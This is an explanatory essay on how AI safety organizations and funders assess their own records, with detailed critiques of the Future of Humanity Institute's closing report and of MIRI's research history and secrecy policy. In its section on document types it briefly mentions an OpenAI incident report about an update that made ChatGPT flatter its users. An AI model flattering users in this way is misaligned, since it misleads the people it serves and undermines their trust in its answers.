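# How AI safety organizations and funders have judged their own record

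## What these documents are and how to test them

AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People work on it in small non-profit research groups, a handful of grantmaking foundations, government bodies that test new models (AI safety institutes), and companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these organizations have published self-evaluations, which are assessments of their own past work. An external evaluation is written by people the organization does not employ, whether or not it paid them.

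### Seven kinds of document

An organization that shuts down may leave a closing report, such as *Future of Humanity Institute 2005–2024: Final Report*, which Anders Sandberg wrote about his Oxford research group. Some organizations publish annual reviews, such as *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Organizations also publish strategy updates when they change course. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wrote its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* after it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

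A post-mortem examines a single project. Redwood Research wrote *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* about its attempt to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. A grant review checks what came of past grants. Funders may write these themselves, but an outside researcher, Nuño Sempere, wrote *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* Government bodies write progress reports for ministers and the public, such as *Frontier AI Taskforce: first progress report* (2023), from the British team that later became the AI Safety Institute. Companies write incident reports after something has gone wrong. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

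How much a reader can infer from one of these documents depends partly on what prompted it. An annual review is due even after a bad year, but post-mortems are optional, so they exist only for projects whose staff thought they had something worth sharing.

### Who the authors write for

Most self-evaluations have several audiences: donors, possible recruits, regulators and the organization's own staff. Recruits want to know that the work matters and that their colleagues would be good, so organizations that need to hire emphasize their mission and talent. A company that expects regulators or litigants to read its incident report has reason to include only narrow facts. Staff who want to learn from a failure need a frank account of who misjudged what, but that account often isn't published.

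Donors are the best-studied audience. Give.org's *Donor Trust Special Report* (2021) cites an unpublished 2020 manuscript by S. Mulesky, who found that people do not reward charities for exceptionally good results but do punish those that admit a programme was ineffective. If the same is true of the people who fund AI safety, candid reporting can lose an organization support but not win it any. Professional grantmakers read far more applications than members of the public do, though, so they may respond differently.

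The economist Lant Pritchett took the argument further, according to a summary by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He asked how an organization full of brilliant, well-meaning people can remain ignorant about whether its programmes work. He thought good evaluations were rare for strategic reasons, and that expense, practical difficulty and ethical worries could not explain their rarity. The people closest to a programme already believe in it and direct their effort at raising money for it, so they may prefer not to test it rigorously if donors do not insist.

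Self-assessments can lack candour even when no donors are involved. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base* found that Bank staff assessed their own projects with "a compliance mindset", which made them less candid. The evaluators blamed an excessive focus on ratings, more attention to volume than to results, and the low value staff placed on the knowledge the assessments produced.

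### Output, outcome and impact

Part of the trouble is that people understand "impact" differently. Give.org surveyed more than 2,100 American adults, and 47% did not know or were not sure what a charity means by it. When Give.org offered definitions, 26% chose reaching defined goals, 22% efficient spending, 18% the quality of the programmes and 14% achievement numbers. An author can show impact in one of these senses and let readers assume another.

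Suppose a summer fellowship trains forty people in AI safety research. The forty graduates are its output, or what the organization produced. An outcome is what changed in the world after the output, such as ten of the graduates taking jobs in the field. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. If seven of the ten would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship's counterfactual impact is three jobs. Donors can learn very little about that impact from a brochure that emphasizes the number of graduates.

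The organization also has a theory of change, the chain of steps by which it expects its work to reduce risk. The fellowship might expect its graduates to join frontier developers, find dangerous flaws in new models, and persuade their employers to fix the flaws before release. If any step fails, the whole chain fails. For example, graduates may join a developer and only help it build faster, which increases the risk even though the outcome looks like success.

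An admission against interest is a statement that could lose its author money, staff or reputation, and is therefore more believable than self-praise. NonProfit PRO's *A nonprofit horror story* describes a good example from outside AI. The charity Evidence Action ran No Lean Season, which gave poor rural households subsidies to migrate for work. The programme grew from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 a year later, and GiveWell listed it as a top charity. Evidence Action then tested the enlarged programme in a randomized trial and announced on its own blog that the subsidies had not had the desired effect on migration and so had not raised incomes or consumption. Other admissions carry less risk. An organization that wants money for a new strategy has a reason to criticize its old one, and an organization writing a closing report no longer has future grants to protect.

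### What happens when outsiders check

Caroline Fiennes, who has run charities and now advises donors, wrote in *Most charities shouldn't evaluate their work* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) that she knew of nobody who had measured the effect of self-reporting among charities. She used evidence from medicine instead, where published trials funded by drug companies are four times as likely as independent ones to favour the company. She also cited a study by the Paul Hamlyn Foundation, a British grantmaker. It found that charities reported outcomes with little or no evidence in "some, though relatively few, instances", which points to a milder problem.

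Global health has better numbers because surveyors can ask people whether they received a pill. *How well do coverage surveys and programmatically reported mass drug administration coverage match?* compares survey results with the share of people that programmes said they had reached in 214 campaigns to give medicine to whole populations, run in 15 countries between 2008 and 2017. Among districts that surveyed the total population, the reported share was at least 10 percentage points too high in 61%, within 10 points of the survey in 35%, and too low in 4%. Honest counting errors should fall on both sides, so these results show a large upward bias. The bias was not universal, since for school-age children programmes overstated coverage in 22% of districts and understated it in 31%. These were public health programmes, so the 61% figure should not be applied to think tanks.

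Paying for reported results seems to make the exaggeration worse. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, paid some governments according to the number of children they reported as vaccinated. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* cites audits, commissioned by Gavi between 2001 and 2005, that could not substantiate at least 20% of the reported doses of one standard vaccine in 20 of 47 countries. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys instead of the official figures and still estimated that the programme had raised vaccination with the same vaccine by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries (95% confidence interval 2 to 14 points). So exaggeration alone is not a good reason to reject a self-evaluation, because the achievement behind it may be real.

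Education research offers a closer parallel to comparing a think tank's own review with an outsider's. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations*, used a database of studies of school programmes and found substantially larger effects where the programme's developer had run or commissioned the study. They also found evidence against the explanation that developers who commission studies have better programmes. Kappan, an education magazine, reports other possible explanations from Rebecca Wolf. Developers may leave unfavourable results unpublished, exclude pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests, all of which they can do without lying.

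The most direct evidence on non-profits comes from Uganda. In *Promoting transparency in the NGO sector*, Burger and Owens (2008) compared what 300 non-governmental organizations claimed about themselves with assessments from the people they served, and reported "a high incidence of misrepresentation". Fear of getting caught kept organizations more honest about financial transparency, while a wish to save face seemed to drive false claims about consulting the community. This suggests that an AI safety group's claims about its budget, which outsiders can look up, deserve more trust than its claims about how much policymakers valued its advice.

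A follow-up, *Do better-performing nongovernmental organizations report more accurately?* (Dang, Burger and Owens, 2021), tested financial accounts against Benford's law, under which genuine figures begin with a 1 far more often than with a 9. The accounts of a quarter of the organizations showed signs of possible misreporting. Organizations that beneficiaries rated higher tended to have more credible accounts, so accurate reporting may be weak evidence of good work.

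Organizations may not want outsiders to evaluate them. *Do development organizations like to hear contrary findings* (2013), by the economist Chris Blattman, describes an experiment in which five researchers emailed 1,419 microfinance institutions, offering to help evaluate their lending. Some emails cited a study that found microcredit effective, and others cited a study by the same authors that found it ineffective. About 10% responded favourably to the positive emails and about 5% to the negative ones. The experimenters attributed the difference to confirmation bias. A commenter who had led the microfinance group Freedom from Hunger for two decades thought it was common sense. In the commenter's view, such trials disrupt operations for months and seldom answer practitioners' questions, and an email from strangers that opens by belittling the recipient's work does not promise a useful partnership.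 Another reader thought the negative email overstated the research, which would have made its senders less credible to anyone who knew the literature. Both objections have force, and the experiment cannot separate dislike of bad news from distrust of the senders.

External evaluators also make errors. *Measuring Microfinance* (2012), a study from an area of Nepal where lenders had just arrived, attributes the gap between practitioners' large claims and researchers' small estimates to two biases. Practitioners overstated the effect of microfinance, and the researchers' method probably understated it.

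### Six questions for every document

Six questions help to sort informative self-evaluations from the other kind.

1. Did the organization state its goal beforehand? An author who picks the goal afterwards can always have met it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group rates the Bank's projects against the objectives in the original design, or against formally amended ones.

2. Does the author count failures along with successes? Fiennes and Berger, in *Oops*, confess that when they ran non-profits they both buried unflattering research or shared only the best parts of it. A list of a funder's ten proudest grants is of little use without the number of grants it made.

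3. Does the author estimate what would have happened anyway? Even a rough guess, with reasons, gives critics something to argue with.

4. Does the author give the costs? Twenty papers from three researchers and twenty papers from sixty are different achievements. Staff time belongs in the sum, since the same people could have worked on something else.

5. Did anyone outside check, and how hard did they look? The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reviews every self-evaluation of a completed Bank project and finished 307 such reviews in fiscal year 2025. But these are desk reviews, which rest on the project team's own report and an interview with its last leader, and the reviewers belong to the same institution.

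6. Did behaviour change afterwards? Lessons are cheap to write down. Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* gives figures for 147 recommendations that the evaluators made to the Bank over four years: only 20% of the follow-up actions rated as "complete", and 52% as "high or complete".

### Why AI safety is harder to judge than vaccination

The catastrophe that most of these organizations exist to prevent has not happened. We would see the same thing if their work had succeeded, if it had made no difference, or if the danger had been small all along. Researchers can judge a vaccination programme by comparing death rates before and after it, or with those in places it did not reach, but they have no world with advanced AI and without safety research to compare with ours.

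A paper may also take years to affect how a developer trains its models, if it ever does, and by then many other people have worked on the same idea. Evaluators therefore rely on intermediate results, such as a method a company adopted, a clause in a law, or a job a graduate took. To learn what would have happened otherwise, they often have to ask the people involved, for example through alumni surveys, and those people may flatter the organization or misremember.

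A few funders pay for most of the non-profit work, and Open Philanthropy is by far the largest. Someone who knows the field well enough to evaluate an organization has quite possibly received money from the same funder, or hopes to. That makes a harsh review personally risky to write, and it makes it hard for readers to know how far to trust a friendly one. One advantage of the concentration is that a large funder can demand information that an ordinary donor would never see, although it may not publish what it learns. In a 2025 study by GEO, *Learning and Evaluation*, 96% of American grantmakers said they had evaluated their work at least occasionally between 2022 and 2024, up from 77% in the 2017 edition. An earlier survey of 127 foundation staff, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy covered in *Foundations Embrace Evaluation but Not Transparency, Study Finds* (2016), suggested that foundations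 may keep such findings to themselves.

Most charities don't publish evaluations of their impact. In an early search that took two years, GiveWell found that only 19 of 320 international charities had done so. AI safety organizations that close quietly usually publish nothing, because the staff have found other jobs, no donor wants to pay for the writing, and a founder who hopes to raise money again has little to gain from explaining in detail what went wrong. The surviving documents therefore come disproportionately from organizations that lasted or were prominent enough for outsiders to demand an explanation.

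## The Future of Humanity Institute's final report

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival and the long-term effects of new technologies. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. He directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. At first Bostrom had three salaried researchers, who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI began to turn towards artificial intelligence in 2011, and Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it fame and larger grants. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff.

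Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute since January 2006, wrote the closing report and released it with the news of the closure. Sandberg (2024) describes the report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, as an epitaph and an oral history. He warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete, and that colleagues would have emphasized other things. The report has 92 pages, including a 25-page appendix of photographs. A history of the institute and a long survey of its research fill most of the rest, and the lessons take up about five pages.

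### What Sandberg counts as success and failure

Under the heading "What we did well", Sandberg mostly gives advice to anyone who might start a similar institute. He recommends working on topics before they are fashionable and staying with them long enough to build a field. He also recommends choosing long-term money with few conditions over a bigger grant, and operations staff who are curious about the research. He advises hiring from many disciplines, but complains that Oxford's rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy.

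"Where we failed" has fewer than 200 words. FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. It made "serious missteps" when communicating with other parts of the university, because its staff misjudged how people there would take their messages. FHI also needed more internal structure as it grew, and Sandberg thinks it "somewhat failed" to add that structure gracefully.

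These admissions were easy to make. Sandberg does not blame any individual, describe a specific misstep or say when one happened. Potential funders of a successor may have little patience for university politics themselves, so some could even count the first admission in the institute's favor.

Former staff described a more serious failure, the overwork of administrators, which Sandberg presents as praiseworthy. He quotes Bostrom's praise for the "heroic efforts" of FHI's administrators, including Tanya Singh, who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Pablo (2024) posted extracts from the report, under the title *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways of doing good. Former colleagues replied. Carrick Flynn, who had also worked in FHI's administration, confirmed Singh's hours. He was grateful for such sacrifices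 but wrote that they had "terrible consequences" for people's health, families and sometimes careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another former administrator, was bothered that FHI praised people for working absurd hours when it could have fixed the cause early on.

Sandberg recommends contracts of two or three years, because FHI wanted to take chances on unusual people and Oxford could hardly dismiss anyone. He estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it hired. In the discussion under Pablo's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that such contracts deter mid-career academics with families, who will not give up a permanent job for a temporary one. Sandberg was more candid in a personal blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), where he conceded that the contracts were bad for careers and "really bit us once we could not hire".

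### The missing assessment of the research

None of the failures in "Where we failed" concerns FHI's research or its effects. This omission is defensible, because FHI's method was to check whether a neglected topic could be studied, produce a first result and hand the topic on, so the value of its work depends on what other people do with it over decades. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg writes that nobody can evaluate FHI yet, and compares the question to asking whether the French Revolution was a good thing. The closure also followed the quarrel with the Faculty, not a mistake in a paper.

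But Sandberg already claims some successes for FHI. He writes that progress in machine learning vindicated its early interest in AI "to some extent", that a 2019 report by his colleague Eric Drexler anticipated many later developments, and that the biosafety team showed good foresight about the coronavirus in early 2020. He also cites a 1997 paper in which Bostrom forecast that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg was writing in 2024, but he does not say whether the forecast was right.

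FHI did set itself a goal in advance, announcing on its first website in October 2005 that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Sandberg reprints this and the later versions in an appendix, and cheerfully calls one of them bland and two of them boastful. Most organizations would have let their old mission statements disappear. He asks whether FHI met the original goal but leaves the answer to the future. He could at least have compared FHI with other groups working on the same questions, or identified the projects that failed.

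Scattered through the history are three admissions about the research that an independent evaluator would probably have put near the front. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, a very large output for such a small group, but Sandberg concedes that a "fair amount" of this may have served to satisfy grant conditions and had less to do with the questions FHI cared about. A later collaboration with the reinsurance company Amlin, which paid £0.9 million, was "not a natural fit". By about 2010 FHI's staff had concluded that human enhancement, their main subject in the early years, would probably matter much less in the near future than AI or global catastrophes.

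The most damaging admission appears only in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*. Sandberg writes that FHI's intellectual failure, if it had one, was probably that its members developed a shared model of the world and the future that needed more constant challenge. This matters more than anything in "Where we failed", because a shared model of the future was close to being FHI's main product. He also writes that they did not consistently reach the deepest questions, and often noted a promising problem and moved on after their methods failed on it. He introduces the post as thoughts that did not fit into the report or came to him later, so he may not have been hiding these admissions.

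Sandberg also never considers whether FHI's influence did harm. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that Elon Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence* and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Both men helped found OpenAI in 2015. Ough also credits Jan Leike, who had spent time at FHI, with helping create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its behaviour. The method came out of safety research, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. FHI's own researchers had modelled how a race between AI developers could push them to neglect safety. An honest account of FHI's effects would need to discuss both the possibility that its warnings made the founders of AI companies more careful and the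 possibility that they made them hurry.

### Claims of influence

Sandberg lists many contacts with governments. The UK parliament invited eight people from FHI to present their work. Toby Ord, one of its philosophers, advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted him in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021. FHI staff co-wrote a report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister mentioned favourably. During the pandemic they set up a forecasting website that reached 10,000 users a day. This is good evidence that officials paid attention to FHI's work. Sandberg goes further and writes of "significant academic and policy impact", but he does not identify a law, a budget or a government decision that would have been different without FHI.

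Some of the claims seem inflated. Sandberg writes that the UN invited Bostrom to address its 70th General Assembly. Ough, apparently describing the same visit, says Bostrom briefed a UN committee in October 2015. Sandberg also ranks a paper on government measures against COVID-19 among the ten most widely referenced in the history of the journal *Science*. He gives no source for the ranking, which is hard to believe if he means citations in other papers.

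The organizations that grew out of FHI are stronger evidence, because specific people link them to it. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. FHI's AI governance programme, which grew into its largest team, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. A blog that FHI helped to start in 2006 led to LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI safety took place. BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* quotes a farewell message on FHI's website, in which FHI observed that leading AI laboratories and government agencies now pursue topics that once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". The progress of AI would have drawn many of them to these topics anyway, and nobody at FHI estimated how much sooner they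 started because of its work.

Several of the ideas that Sandberg credits to FHI predate it. He writes that many basic concepts were "originally invented at FHI", and the first foundational one he lists is existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. In his footnotes, he traces that concept to a paper Bostrom published in 2002, three years before FHI existed. Differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, comes from the same paper. "Astronomical waste" is the argument that a delay in settling the universe forfeits enormous value but extinction would forfeit far more. Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg calls the 2003 paper that introduced it "pre-FHI". He also counts among the products of FHI's work a play and a prizewinning novel inspired by Bostrom's simulation argument, which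 proposes that we may live in a computer simulation. Ough dates that argument to 2001.

This matters for judging FHI's counterfactual impact, even though Bostrom founded the institute and led it throughout. He had these ideas without an institute, so FHI can take credit only for developing and spreading them. FHI has a much better claim to the "unilateralist's curse", which comes from a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas. The curse is that when any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member may go ahead with something harmful even if everyone means well.

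Sandberg anticipates the objection. He admits before his survey of the research that the list "may look like claiming credit", and says that for many of the topics FHI was not the only early actor and associates elsewhere often did "the lion's share" of building the field. This is a real concession, but he rarely says which topics he means, so a reader can't use it to correct any particular claim. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar at FHI, worded his own list more carefully. In a comment under Pablo's post, he named 14 insights for which FHI could claim "significant credit". Another commenter responded to the enthusiasm by saying that a typical philosophy faculty would think it a very short list of papers for nearly two decades.

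### How the institute ended

FHI was not short of money when it began to decline. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, funded by what was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history. By July 2022 the foundation's grants to FHI totaled more than $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page. Sandberg reports that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped FHI from hiring. He does not say how much was left or what became of it.

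Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Staff called this amount of work "the Oxford". In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and FHI gradually lost its lead researchers and most of its junior ones. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

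The press largely repeated FHI's version, which was almost the only one available in the week of the closure. Bostrom spoke of "death by bureaucracy" in the Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024), and *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quoted him on a "pressure to conform". *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, attributed the closure to the Faculty's decisions, based on FHI's farewell message and Sandberg's report. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* also quoted the farewell message.

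Yet about forty pages after the "suffocation" passage, Sandberg admits that FHI neglected the relationship and blundered in its communications. Both accounts can be true, since administrators may well be slower and stricter with people who ignore their rules, but he never connects them. Anyone who reads only his history will not learn that FHI had done anything to annoy the Faculty. He is fairer in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, where he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of sheltering holes and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and could make room only by upsetting its neighbours.

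Ough supplies much of the missing detail. The Faculty reprimanded FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly charge. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the deeper problem was that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also become larger than the Faculty that housed it. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and the request was poorly received.

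Some of the blame fell on Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed FHI's training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and explained why in a letter he showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff, and put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it to them. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but had set FHI back administratively by about a year. Sandberg addresses the same problem in his report by remarking that adding structure without a "lack of delegation" is tricky.

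Former staff disagree about how to divide the responsibility. Flynn, who had dealt with the 308 emails, wrote in the discussion under Pablo's post that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Ó hÉigeartaigh told another commenter that the biggest single cause was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship. He recalled that when he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He started meeting the man once a month, and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it sometimes followed a procedure it had been ignoring. He accepted that this might no longer have worked in later years. One commenter defended Bostrom's stubbornness, saying it had preserved FHI's intellectual independence for longer than similar institutes had managed. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that the independence was worth fighting for,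 but said that most of the administrative battles he remembered had little to do with it.

His evidence deserves extra weight because he had worked for FHI and admired much of what Bostrom built. But he knows most about the early 2010s, and the freeze came in 2020. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, another group concerned with the long-term future, had survived in the same Faculty, so hostility to the subject can't be the whole explanation. That institute's work also looked more like conventional philosophy, which would have made it easier to host than FHI, however well FHI was managed.

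Oxford has not given its own account of the closure. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university repeated its earlier statement that it regularly reviews its research structures, had decided to close FHI and recognized the institute's "important contribution". Chris Timpson, the Faculty's chair since 2018, declined to comment. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020. He wrote on his website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", which seems to conflict with Sandberg's view that it could have achieved far more.

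### The old email and FTX

Sandberg leaves out the most public crisis in FHI's history. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, wrote to a mailing list that black people were "more stupid" than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. According to Ough, Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile P. Torres, had found the email, and published it himself in January 2023 with an apology repudiating it. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology. Torres and other critics treated both documents as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Sandberg cites a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence in a section on the ethics of human enhancement, but does not mention this criticism.

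The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or working for FHI. Staff who asked about the institute's future were told that this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Within months of his return, the Faculty announced that it would let the remaining contracts lapse. During these years senior staff had tried to save FHI by appointing a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving Oxford, but none of these plans succeeded.

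Sandberg knew about the email, since he had posted Bostrom's apology for it on Twitter. He may have thought that it had no place in a memorial, or that it was irrelevant to the closure. Bostrom says the university told him it was irrelevant, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But even if the email played no part in the decision, the suspension left FHI without its director while its survival was in doubt, and any history of its final years should include that.

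The report also does not mention FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in late 2022 after defrauding its customers. Ough writes that FHI staff were among the people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas that summer, when Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes, and that the collapse tarnished FHI along with his other allies. He does not report that FHI received any of the money, so omitting FTX distorts the story less than omitting the months when FHI had no working director.

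## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's admission that its research had failed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years its staff mostly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to full-time technical research. In 2020 its leaders announced that their main research project had largely failed. Unlike Sandberg's list of FHI's failures, this admission was about the research itself, and it came from an organization that planned to continue and would need more money. But MIRI had kept most of the work secret, so outsiders could not check its leaders' judgment.

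### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, wrote the first serious public assessment of the institute's record, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and argued that donors would probably do more for its mission by not giving it money.

The institute wanted to develop what it called "Friendliness" theory, an account of how to give a superhumanly intelligent machine goals that suit human beings. Karnofsky had three objections.

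1. Suppose the institute built such a machine, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment first.
2. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. He thought advanced AI could work as a "tool" in the same way, and that the institute had ignored this safer option.
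3. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He was just as critical of the organization. Its only clear goals were basic, such as designing a new website, and the others were vague, such as "publish more papers". Its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational, but had few impressive achievements to support that view. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and Karnofsky had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

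Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from it had ever asked for their advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known researcher, wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization. Yudkowsky's admission is more impressive, because Muehlhauser had little to lose by criticizing the management he replaced.

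They conceded less on the substance. Yudkowsky argued that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. A system administrator added that people naturally let a program act on its own once it answers questions reliably. Muehlhauser explained that the institute had focused mostly on building a following because, until recently, it could not have funded or staffed a research team. Karnofsky replied that an organization with such a broad mission has to be more impressive overall, because donors have fewer specific results to hold it to. The institute's switch to research in 2013 gave donors something more specific to judge.

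### The mathematics of idealized agents

MIRI published its first research agenda, Agent Foundations, in 2014. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the area with the most problems ready to work on was "highly reliable agent designs", meaning systems that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself, but theorists often model an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking down at a board. MIRI's researchers studied the resulting difficulties in simplified mathematical form. For example, they asked what probability a machine should give to a mathematical statement that would take too long to check. Their best-known answer is a theory called logical induction.

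MIRI did not expect engineers to use any of this directly. Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director by 2016, called the aim "deconfusion", which meant enabling people to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, at ten he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He hoped MIRI could work out similar concepts for AI alignment before anyone built a dangerous system.

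In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Four of them had been written up, and two of the foundation's four technical advisors reviewed each of those. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote further reviews. Daniel Dewey, who managed the foundation's AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

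The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper that a reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy said its advisors saw the total output as comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

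The sample may have understated MIRI's abilities, because the foundation had asked for work by newer staff to see what an extra hire would add. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, since they lacked time for enough discussion. Giving this warning beforehand was reasonable, but it also meant MIRI did not have to treat a bad review as evidence against the research.

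Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway, after considering a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. It doubted its own judgement, wanted more variety in the field, and credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment of machine values as early as 2001, when few others did. It warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Dewey published a fuller account of his views in 2017.

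Karnofsky was one of the three people behind this decision. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Dario Amodei, a technical advisor who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part. Both had commented on Karnofsky's 2012 draft. Another advisor, Paul Christiano, had previously collaborated with MIRI and was the most optimistic about its work. The foundation complained that few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI.

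### The secret research of 2017

MIRI began a second line of research in 2017. Soares (2018) described its themes in *2018 Update* but withheld the technical details. Developers train today's AI models by gradient descent, in which software adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the reasoning that results, so it is hard to tell what such a system is aiming at. MIRI wanted an entirely different foundation for powerful AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians it had relied on before.

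Soares was optimistic, writing that none of his colleagues expected the research to die out soon and that some hoped it might eventually help with every basic alignment problem. But he admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI also did not aim to match the speed or computational efficiency of existing methods, so even if the project succeeded, developers who wanted safety might have had to accept a method that was slower or used more computing power.

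The same post announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone made a specific case for releasing them, usually that publication would improve safety. Soares gave several reasons:

- Deeper understanding might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Some discoveries are harmless in this respect, such as interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation without making it any faster. Others resemble probability theory, which was central to the invention of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a new idea would be.
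- Researchers who knew this held back from some lines of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private.
- Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders had found MIRI's earlier papers useful. Soares compared the work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which became far more useful after James Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into equations.

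Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce the scientific feedback it received, and make it harder to raise money because donors could not see whether the work deserved support. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it had become workable partly because money was less scarce. So MIRI could accept being harder to evaluate because it already had donors who trusted it.

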